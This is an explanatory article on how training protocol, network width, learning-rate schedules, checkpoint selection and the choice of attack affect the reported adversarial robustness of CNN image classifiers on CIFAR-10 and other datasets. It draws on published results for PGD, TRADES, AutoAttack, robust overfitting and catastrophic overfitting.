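# How training protocol and network width affect the reported adversarial robustness of CNN classifiers

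## How a robust accuracy figure is produced

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model suited to images. A CNN classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The class with the highest probability is its prediction. Someone with access to the network can work out which small changes to the pixels will most disrupt that prediction. The result is often an adversarial example, a picture that looks the same to a person but that the network misclassifies.

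Researchers have proposed many ways of training networks to withstand such changes. They compare these defences by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Some papers instead give robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Natural accuracy is the share the network classifies correctly when the images are unchanged. Researchers usually measure both on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

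The robust accuracy published for a defence, say 56.6%, also depends on the size of the network, the details of the training run and the attack. Each of these can shift the figure by several percentage points.

### Filters and width

A filter is a small block of numbers, or weights, that slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, or channel, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. The number of filters in a layer is its width. A layer with 16 filters outputs 16 channels, and every filter in the next layer spans all 16.

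Widening a network adds many weights because each filter must also cover the extra input channels. A 3×3 filter over 16 channels has 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 weights, so a layer of 16 such filters has 2,304. Widening the layer tenfold, to 160 channels in and 160 out, gives each filter 1,440 weights and the layer 230,400, a hundred times as many.

Most of the robustness literature varies width using the family of networks introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). Each network has a first layer of 16 filters, followed by three stages with 16k, 32k and 64k filters per layer, where k is the widening factor. Each stage is a stack of blocks, and each block has two 3×3 layers plus a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The name WRN-d-k gives the depth d and the widening factor k. The depth is six times the number of blocks per stage, plus four (*The Impact of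 Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019), so a 34-layer network has five blocks in each stage.

WRN-34-1 has 16, 32 and 64 filters in its three stages, and WRN-34-10 has 160, 320 and 640. Summed over all layers, WRN-34-1 has a little under half a million weights and WRN-34-10 has about 46 million, three quarters of them in the last stage.

### The perturbation limit and the training objective

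Researchers limit how much an attack can change each colour value in an image, because an attack with no limit would always succeed. This limit, ε, is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Colour values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attack can raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each) by at most 8.

The standard defence trains the network on the worst images within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

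min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct class and δ for the change to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The inner maximum is the attack, which changes the image to make the loss as large as possible, and the outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep that largest loss low.

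Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of this size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it in repeated small steps:

new x = clip( x + α · sign of the gradient of L with respect to x )

If a colour value is 120 in the original image and the limit is 8, the attack can change it to anything from 112 to 128. Suppose that after a random start and a few steps the value is 127, the step size α is 2, and the gradient at this value is +0.004, meaning that a small increase would raise the loss. The step uses only the gradient's sign, so the value goes up by the full 2, to 129, and clipping brings it back to the limit of 128. If the gradient were −0.004, the value would drop to 125. The same step also moves all the other values in the image.

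PGD adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of training images and then updates the weights on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per batch on CIFAR-10. They justified the update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the outer loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily. Training is slow because every update needs several extra passes through the network. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

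Zhang and colleagues also proposed the best-known variant, TRADES. They start from the observation that robust error has two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right until the attack. One of their networks has a natural accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61%, so 15.08% of the test images belong to the first part and 28.31% to the second. TRADES gives each part its own term:

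min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { L(f(x), y) + λ · max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) }

where f(x) is the network's set of class probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on unchanged images. The second ignores the correct class altogether and penalises any difference between the predictions before and after the attack. The regularization strength λ sets the balance. (Zhang and colleagues write this weight as 1/λ, while later papers mostly write it as λ; their "1/λ = 6" is the later "λ = 6".) With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy from 44.68% to 50.64% and cut natural accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%.

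Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, write the PGD adversarial training objective in the same form, as the natural loss plus λ times the increase in loss under attack. At λ = 1 the natural loss cancels out, leaving Mądry and colleagues' objective. Other values are possible, so PGD adversarial training also has a λ to tune.

### From a training run to a table

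Researchers also choose training settings that the objective does not specify. An epoch is one pass through the training images, which takes 391 weight updates on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The learning rate sets the size of each update. It commonly starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at chosen epochs, which is called learning-rate decay. Weight decay discourages large weights by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each update. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network from some point in the run. Robust accuracy can fall late in training, so it matters which checkpoint researchers report. The sound way to choose is with validation data, which are training images set aside and never trained on. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, set aside 1,000 images for this purpose in one of their experiments.

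Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, give enough detail to follow a single figure all the way. Their WRN-34-10, after PGD adversarial training, has a natural accuracy of 86.07% and a robust accuracy of 56.60%. These are the choices behind the second number:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10, with no additional images |
| Architecture | WRN-34-10 |
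| Defence | PGD adversarial training, ε = 8/255 |
| Protocol | 110 epochs; batches of 128; learning rate 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 105; weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴; stochastic gradient descent with momentum |
| Checkpoint | the one with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 |
| Attack | PGD-10: ten steps of 2/255, with five restarts |

Training takes about 43,000 weight updates. The researchers then pick the checkpoint and attack each test image five times with PGD, starting from a different random point each time. An image counts as robust only if all five attacks fail, as they did for 5,660 of the 10,000 images.

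Other groups choose different values for almost every setting. Pang and colleagues compared the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found runs of 30 to 300 epochs, batches of 32 to 256 images and three values of weight decay. A reader who sees only the defence's name and its accuracy cannot tell how much of that accuracy comes from these settings.

### What the attack does to the figure

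The last row of the table is the easiest to study in isolation because changing it requires no new training. Pang and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on the same WRN-34-10. Its robust accuracy was 52.19%, with 441 fewer images classified correctly than under PGD-10. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class and no gradients, the same weights scored 60.07%, almost eight points higher than under AutoAttack.

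The spread between attacks can be much wider. Zhang and colleagues measured one TRADES network's robust accuracy as 56.61% under 20-step PGD, 61.38% under the older DeepFool attack and 81.24% under their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The last figure is less than four points below the network's natural accuracy.

Strict robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the allowed limit. An attack tries only some of these changes, so when it fails, a better attack might still succeed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on strict robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

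Adding steps to a PGD attack does not reliably make it stronger. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 20 to 1,000, robust accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, to 56.43%. Step size can matter more. Wu and colleagues found that 20 steps of 0.007 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) made a stronger attack than the 20 steps of 0.003 common in earlier papers. This may be partly because 20 steps of 0.003 can move a pixel value by at most 0.060, slightly less than the 0.063 between its lowest and highest permitted values, so an attack that starts in the wrong direction has little room to reverse. Similarly, one of Rice and colleagues' networks scored 57.7% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper and 56.8% under their own implementation of PGD, which takes ten larger steps.

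Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to make such decisions. They identified PGD's fixed step size as one of two main causes of its failures. Their version, Auto-PGD, begins with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.

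The other cause is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A network can reach that state just by scaling up its raw scores, without changing its predictions. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost all the gradient entries were zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again. The network's robust accuracy was 79.67% even under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.22% under AutoAttack.

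AutoAttack therefore runs Auto-PGD twice, once with cross-entropy and once with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. This second loss divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so any constant factor cancels. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack, which searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. On the TRADES network that had scored 56.43% under 1,000-step PGD, the four attacks individually gave accuracies of 55.28%, 53.10%, 53.45% and 59.43%. Together they gave 53.08%, slightly lower than the strongest single attack, because they do not all succeed on the same images.

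A stronger attack lowers accuracy by different amounts on different networks, so readers cannot convert one kind of figure into another. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and got a lower figure than the original paper for all but one. The TRADES network dropped by 3.35 points, but 13 of the 49 dropped by more than ten, eight of them by more than thirty. One defence by Wang and Zhang fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, which moved it from ten points above TRADES to 26 points below. Accuracy also dropped on datasets other than CIFAR-10. A network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fell from 33.38% to 27.6% at a limit of 4/255.

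Those are extreme cases, and several of the defences concerned were broken. Ordinary adversarial training shows a milder version of the same problem. Pang and colleagues tried cutting the PGD attack short during training. On an 18-layer network, one setting of this change lowered accuracy by only 0.36 points under PGD-10 but by 2.47 points under AutoAttack.

Smaller differences in test settings also make figures harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues set the perturbation limit at 0.031, or about 7.9/255, rather than 8/255. Pang and colleagues trained and tested TRADES networks at both limits with otherwise identical settings, and in one pair the AutoAttack accuracy was 54.64% at 0.031 and 53.80% at 8/255. Some of that gap could be due to chance because the networks were trained separately. Some papers also report attacks on only part of the test set, which makes their figures less precise.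 With 1,000 images, a figure near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the full 10,000.

The choice of attack can affect which network width has the higher robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34-5 and WRN-34-10 with TRADES at λ = 6 and tested both with four attacks. The narrower network scored higher under PGD (54.50% vs. 54.23%), but the wider one scored higher under the Carlini–Wagner attack (54.02% vs. 53.14%), FAB and Square Attack. All four gaps are below one percentage point, and the PGD gap is smaller than the variation Wu and colleagues saw across repeated training runs of the wider network.

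## The learning-rate schedule and the choice of checkpoint

The timing of learning-rate drops and the choice of checkpoint can change the reported robustness as much as the attack used to evaluate the trained model.

In ordinary training the choice of checkpoint hardly matters, because test accuracy tends to improve until the end and the last checkpoint is usually about the best. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images usually peaks soon after the learning rate first drops and then falls for the rest of the run, even though robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting.

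### The fall on CIFAR-10

The paper's main example is a WRN-28-10 trained for 200 epochs with PGD adversarial training at ε = 8/255. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy under PGD-10 on the 10,000 test images jumps to its peak of 56.8%. It then declines, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs.

The fall shows up only in robust accuracy on images outside the training set. A researcher who watched only the usual measures would miss it, because the loss on attacked training images keeps going down and natural accuracy on the test images rises slightly, from 86.1% when robust accuracy peaks to 86.6% at the end of training.

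How long a run continues after the first learning-rate cut therefore matters, and papers differ widely on this. Pang and colleagues list 18 methods that cut the learning rate in abrupt steps, and these train for between 1 and 150 epochs after the first cut. TRADES has the shortest such period, as its code cuts the rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, close to where robust accuracy would peak. Mądry and colleagues made their first cut at epoch 100 and trained until epoch 200. A comparison of those two final networks is partly a comparison of schedules, since TRADES networks also lose robust accuracy if training continues.

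### Other datasets and other limits

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet. They also tried a second perturbation limit. The usual limit, ℓ∞, caps the change to each colour value separately. The second, ℓ2, caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attack can change a few values a lot or many values a little. Under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, an attack that spreads its change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can change each of the 3,072 values by only about 2.3/255.

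| Dataset | Limit | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
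| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

The "best" figure is the highest robust test accuracy at any checkpoint, and the final figure is the average over the last five epochs. Comparing a maximum with an average slightly exaggerates the drop. This can explain little of the drop on the first three datasets, where the standard deviation over the last five epochs is less than half a point.

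The SVHN runs started at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and their robust accuracy peaked before the first learning-rate drop. In the ℓ2 run, it was already declining after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues infer that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it.

The drops in robust accuracy on ImageNet are the largest and the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues started from published networks and trained them further. The ℓ∞ network's robust accuracy started at 33.6%, reached 37.3% at its best checkpoint and ended at 14.5%. It fluctuated widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points across the last five figures. Natural accuracy also fell, from 63.0% to 49.5%, which did not happen on CIFAR-10, so at least part of the decline looks like a general deterioration of the network. The ℓ2 limit on ImageNet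 is also unclear, because Rice and colleagues give it as 76/255 in their tables, 128/255 in the text and 3 in the appendix.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained at ℓ∞ limits of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Robust overfitting is fairly mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger limits. This may explain why robust accuracy falls only slightly in the ℓ2 rows for SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the high robust accuracies suggest a weaker attack.

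### Abrupt and gradual schedules

Robustness on CIFAR-10 peaks right after a sudden drop in the learning rate and then falls, so a gentler schedule might avoid the fall. Rice and colleagues compared the standard schedule with four smoother ones on CIFAR-10, using a smaller, 18-layer network (ResNet-18).

| Schedule | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Piecewise (standard) | 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150, for 200 epochs |
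| Multiple decay | 0.1, lowered by 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs |
| Linear | 0.1 for 100 epochs, a straight line down to 0.01 over the next 50, then 0.01 for 50 |
| Cosine | from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve, over 200 epochs |
| Cyclic | from 0 up to 0.2 by epoch 80, then back to 0 by epoch 200 |

All four smoother schedules still overfit. Their curves are smoother, but robust accuracy eventually falls, and each peaks at a lower level than the piecewise schedule. Rice and colleagues suggest that a single large drop in the learning rate produces a burst of improvement, while a gradual decline spreads the improvement out and overfitting sets in before it is complete. The cyclic schedule reaches its best checkpoint near the end of the run, so it loses the least robust accuracy by training to the end. Extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final network worse.

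Rice and colleagues then tuned the piecewise schedule. With the standard settings, the best ResNet-18 checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.3%. Moving the first drop to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 gave figures between 52.6% and 53.1%. The learning rates before and after the drop mattered more. Starting at a rate of 0.5 lowered the best figure to 49.0%, and dropping only to 0.05 lowered it to 50.7%. Dropping slightly further than usual, to 0.006, raised it to 54.0%. They report no repeat runs for these figures, so differences of about half a point may be due to chance. Robust overfitting followed the peak in all of these runs.

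### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

If no schedule prevents the fall, the obvious response is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint from the peak. All the "best" figures so far come from checkpoints chosen using the test images. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that this leaks information from the test set.

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new images only if nobody has used it to make decisions about the network. Measured accuracy depends partly on luck, so a researcher who measures many checkpoints and reports the highest figure will tend to overestimate the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 53%, and their measurements are independent with a standard error of 0.5 points. The highest measurement will be about 53.9% on average. The bias is smaller in practice because neighbouring checkpoints get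 mostly the same images right, which makes their measurement errors highly correlated.

Rice and colleagues used robust performance on their 1,000 validation images, rather than the test set, to decide when to stop. The ResNet-18 checkpoint they chose this way has a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy. A thousand images give only a rough estimate of robust accuracy, but they are enough to locate the peak because every checkpoint is evaluated on the same images and accuracy drops by several points after the peak.

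In this case, the leak added at most about 0.2 points, which is still enough to matter in a close ranking. Pang and colleagues reproduce part of a public AutoAttack ranking in which three defences have robust accuracies of 53.74%, 53.51% and 53.42%. The bias also grows with the number of test results a researcher compares. Someone who tunes the learning rate, λ and the stopping point on the test set is picking the highest of hundreds of results. If the new defence gets more of this tuning than the baseline, the bias favours the new defence. Measuring the leak in a particular experiment requires the same validation run that would have avoided it.

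### Other remedies for the fall

Rice and colleagues also looked for ways to train to the end without losing robust accuracy. They tried several standard remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18, each at a range of strengths:

- Weight penalties add a cost for large weights. The ℓ1 penalty adds up the weights' absolute values, and the ℓ2 penalty, which is the same thing as weight decay, adds up their squares.
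- Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image.
- Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.
- The extra data were 500,000 unlabelled photographs, to which an ordinary classifier had assigned labels.

| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation data | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 4.4 |
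| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% | 8.8 or 5.0 |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 2.8 |
| Extra unlabelled data | 59.8% | 52.9% | 6.9 |

(In the first row, the "end of training" figure is for the checkpoint chosen on validation data.)

The ℓ2 row has two values because the published numbers conflict. The main table gives a final robust error of 55.2%, a best of 46.4% and a difference of 55.2, evidently a copying mistake for 8.8. The conference version of the paper by Rice and colleagues has the same mistake. A table in the appendix gives the difference as 8.8 but the final error as 51.4%, which is only 5.0 points above the best. The text doesn't resolve the conflict, because the sentence that gives the final error as 55.2% also calls ℓ2 the best of the weight penalties, which is true only if the error is 51.4%. With either value, the network's final robust error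 is at least four points higher than that of the early-stopped network.

By the end of training, none of the remedies had beaten early stopping. The weight penalties prevented the fall in robust accuracy only at high strengths, which constrained the network so much that it did poorly on the training images too. Mixup reduced the fall, but the network's natural accuracy ended at 76.7%, compared with 81.8% for the early-stopped network.

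With extra data, robust accuracy at the end of training averaged 52.9%, about the same as with early stopping, but it varied by almost ten points from epoch to epoch and peaked at 59.8%. Sampling error in the test set can't explain swings of that size, because the standard error is only 0.5 points. The network's robustness must be changing between epochs, so one can use a validation set to choose a good epoch. Combining extra data with early stopping was the only approach that clearly improved on early stopping alone.

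### Stopping the attack early, and warm-up

Some papers use "early stopping" for an unrelated technique that shortens the attack on each training image, not the training run. In 2020, Jingfeng Zhang and others proposed ending the attack soon after the network misclassifies the image, so that the network trains on easier examples. The number of extra attack steps allowed after misclassification grows by one at set epochs. Pang and colleagues tested three versions of this rule on two networks.

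| Network | Epochs at which the allowance grows | Natural accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | (full attack) | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| ResNet-18 | 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |
| WRN-34-10 | (full attack) | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-10 | 40 and 70 | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
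| WRN-34-10 | 40 and 100 | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% |
| WRN-34-10 | 60 and 100 | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% |

The technique raises natural accuracy by two to four points. It lowers robust accuracy by about one point at most under PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.8 points under AutoAttack, which means that much of its apparent advantage comes from PGD-10 being the weaker test.

Pang and colleagues also tested warm-up, which raises a setting gradually from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. They applied it separately to the learning rate and the perturbation limit, on both networks. It made very little difference. All twelve AutoAttack figures are below those without warm-up, but by no more than 0.49 points. Each network has only one run without warm-up as its baseline, and a slightly lucky baseline would make all of that network's warm-up runs look worse, so the twelve figures are not independent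 evidence of harm.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting is also easy to confuse with a much more severe failure that mainly affects forms of adversarial training that use less computation. Some of these replace PGD with a single large step, usually the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) compares the two methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. FGSM with a random start took 0.86 hours and gave a robust accuracy of 43.34% under AutoAttack. PGD adversarial training took 2.34 hours and gave 48.33%.

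Single-step training can collapse without warning. In one run in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The collapse did not show in the training loss because the network still resisted the single-step attack used in training. Accuracy under that attack often rises during a collapse, sometimes above natural accuracy.

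Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *SORA*. They took a collapsed network that had trained at a limit of 8/255 and attacked it with single steps of various sizes. It held up well against some, such as 6/255, but badly against others, such as 2/255. An attack that always takes a large step of the same size tests the network only at certain distances from the original image. The network can lower its loss by classifying images correctly at those distances, while the region in between becomes badly distorted. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the errors in that region.

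Rice and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting by the images on which each can be detected. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, because the network has learned to resist only the weak attack used in training. In robust overfitting, the network does resist the training attack on the training images, and its robustness to that attack falls only on new images.

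The same single-step method can suffer either collapse or ordinary robust overfitting, depending partly on the schedule. Rice and colleagues tried FGSM with a step of 10/255, the size earlier work had recommended for short runs, and training collapsed on the long piecewise schedule. Reducing the step to 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy still fell from a best of 46.3% to 40.2% at the end through ordinary robust overfitting. A 50-epoch cyclic schedule avoided both problems and finished at 46.8%, slightly above the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. Shorter runs underperformed, and longer ones overfitted. A single-step defence that does well in a short run may therefore fail when trained for longer.

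Recent methods aim to detect the collapse before it happens. Teymourian and colleagues compare the loss gradient at the attack's starting point with the gradient at its end point. The two agree when the loss changes smoothly between the points and diverge as the loss surface becomes distorted. The check adds almost no computation because training already computes nearly everything it needs. In one CIFAR-10 run, the agreement began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before a visible gap opened between FGSM and PGD accuracy. Their training method, SORA, uses a related measure to shorten the attack step when the surface is curved, and also varies the step randomly across the image. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a simpler safeguard, which monitors robust accuracy on validation images and resets the weights to their running average when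 that accuracy dips.

A single-step method that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on other datasets. Teymourian and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with several such methods on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. N-FGSM and AAER, which were designed to prevent the collapse, ended with robust accuracies of 1.90% and 1.89% under AutoAttack, while SORA reached 35.54%. The differences were much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where N-FGSM reached 15.52%, AAER 17.18% and SORA 18.56%.

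### What recent papers do

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 follow Rice and colleagues' advice on when to stop training. You and Lee train for 100 epochs, cut the learning rate at epochs 70 and 85, and keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation data. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses a similar procedure, running a new PGD attack on the validation images after every epoch and using Auto-PGD and AutoAttack only for the final test. Choosing the checkpoint with a faster attack and testing it with a stronger one saves a great deal of computation. The chosen checkpoint may not be quite the best under the stronger attack, but it is chosen without using the test images.

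Reporting only the best checkpoint hides what happened later in training. You and Lee describe single-step training with a random start as highly prone to catastrophic overfitting, yet their table gives it a respectable robust accuracy of 47.28% under PGD-10. A checkpoint chosen for its robust accuracy would come from before any collapse, so the table cannot show whether one occurred.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports two figures for each method, one for the best checkpoint on validation data and one for the last. One of the methods is BETA-AT, which gives the attack and the training separate objectives. At the best checkpoint, BETA-AT is about as robust as PGD adversarial training and TRADES. At the last checkpoint it is well ahead, because the other methods have declined and it has not. This stability is its main advantage, and the best checkpoints alone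 would have hidden it. The last checkpoints alone would have made BETA-AT look like a much stronger defence.

Another response is to use the same schedule for every method. In *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), Pan and Yao compare more than twenty fast training methods using the same architectures, schedules, optimizers and learning-rate policies, and no extra data. Differences in schedule therefore can't explain the results, although a shared schedule can still suit some methods better than others.

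The choice of checkpoint still matters with newer optimizers. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Muon, a recent alternative to stochastic gradient descent, speeds up the early part of adversarial training but does not by itself prevent the late fall in robustness. For the networks in that study trained against several kinds of perturbation limit at once, the last checkpoint can be much weaker than the best under the combined attacks. The paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy under all the attacks together, because natural accuracy and robustness to a single kind of attack are unreliable guides.

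## Why robust accuracy falls late in training

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and the attack fails to change the prediction. Wu and colleagues tracked these two conditions separately while training WRN-34 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. Natural accuracy held steady late in training, and they traced the fall in robust accuracy mainly to perturbation stability, the share of test images whose predicted class, right or wrong, stays the same under attack.

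PGD adversarial training shows the same pattern. Natural accuracy minus robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly until they are attacked. In Rice and colleagues' main run, that share grew from 29.3% at the robust peak to 38.0% at the end of training, while natural accuracy barely changed.

The late drop in robust accuracy comes from falling stability, but this doesn't explain why stability falls. An untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and Wu and colleagues saw stability decline throughout training. Early on, natural accuracy rises fast enough to outweigh this decline. An explanation must account for why stability on test images keeps falling after natural accuracy levels off, while robust accuracy on the training images continues to rise.

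### Memorised training images

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that the network starts to memorise images whose labels no longer suit them after the attack alters them. Training normally uses one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Suppose a photograph of a cat already looks somewhat like a dog. After an attack, a sensible prediction might be 60% cat and 40% dog, but the loss keeps pushing the network towards 100% cat. The network can reach that prediction only by learning peculiarities of that one photograph.

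Networks have enough capacity to memorise their training images during adversarial training. Dong and colleagues gave the images random labels, so a network could fit them only by memorising individual images. A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES still matched nearly 100% of these labels under attack. PGD adversarial training failed to converge on the same labels unless it began with the loss on unchanged images and phased in the attacks. Weight decay, data augmentation and dropout did little to prevent memorisation, which may be why standard remedies for overfitting worked poorly for Rice and colleagues.

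Dong and colleagues also found that different networks largely find the same images hard. They trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean identical orders. The late fall in robust accuracy disappeared when the perturbation limit was small, as one would expect if one-hot labels suit lightly altered images better.

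Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it. An image that the network was unsure about early on can therefore keep an unsure prediction. They compared it with other methods on ResNet-18, choosing the best checkpoint on the test set:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Best, PGD-10 | End, PGD-10 | Fall (points) |
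|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 52.64% | 44.92% | 7.72 |
| with label smoothing | 53.70% | 48.90% | 4.80 |
| with co-teaching | 51.27% | 50.52% | 0.75 |
| with distillation and weight averaging | 54.89% | 53.80% | 1.09 |
| with temporal ensembling | 55.79% | 54.83% | 0.96 |

Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, helps much less than temporal ensembling, which adapts to each image. Co-teaching, in which two networks filter out suspect training images for each other, also nearly removes the fall, but at a lower level of accuracy. Both results are consistent with the memorisation explanation, but neither confirms it, because temporal ensembling constrains the predictions on all images and co-teaching changes the amount of training data.

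Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, varied the number of hard images in the training set. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its peak robust accuracy. On ResNet-18, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. They then built training sets in which these "unlearnable" images replaced up to 20% of the images that every network had classified correctly. Networks trained with more unlearnable images lost more robust test accuracy and had a wider gap between training and test. Part of the loss could come from having fewer learnable images, since each replacement removed one.

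They also studied distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's probabilities instead of one-hot labels. Averaged over five distillation methods, the student's robust accuracy fell 7.23 points from its peak when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, and 0.53 points when the teacher was uncertain about them. Those figures come from one teacher of each kind, but uncertainty on these images was also associated with more robust students across a larger collection of teachers.

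Memorising a few thousand images could make other images easier to attack without reducing natural accuracy much. To fit a mislabelled image, a network has to change its prediction in some region around that image. Few unchanged test images will lie in that region, but an attack can push others into it. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when classifiers were trained with deliberately wrong labels, robust accuracy dropped sharply as the share of wrong labels grew, while natural accuracy declined much more slowly.

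The evidence on width fits this account less well. Lee and Chung found only 1,697 unlearnable images for WRN-28-10, about a third as many as for ResNet-18. If the number of unlearnable images determined the size of the fall, the wider network should lose much less robust accuracy. Yet on the same 200-epoch schedule, Rice and colleagues' WRN-28-10 lost 8.2 points and Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 7.72. Perhaps a larger network has fewer images left to memorise but memorises them more thoroughly.

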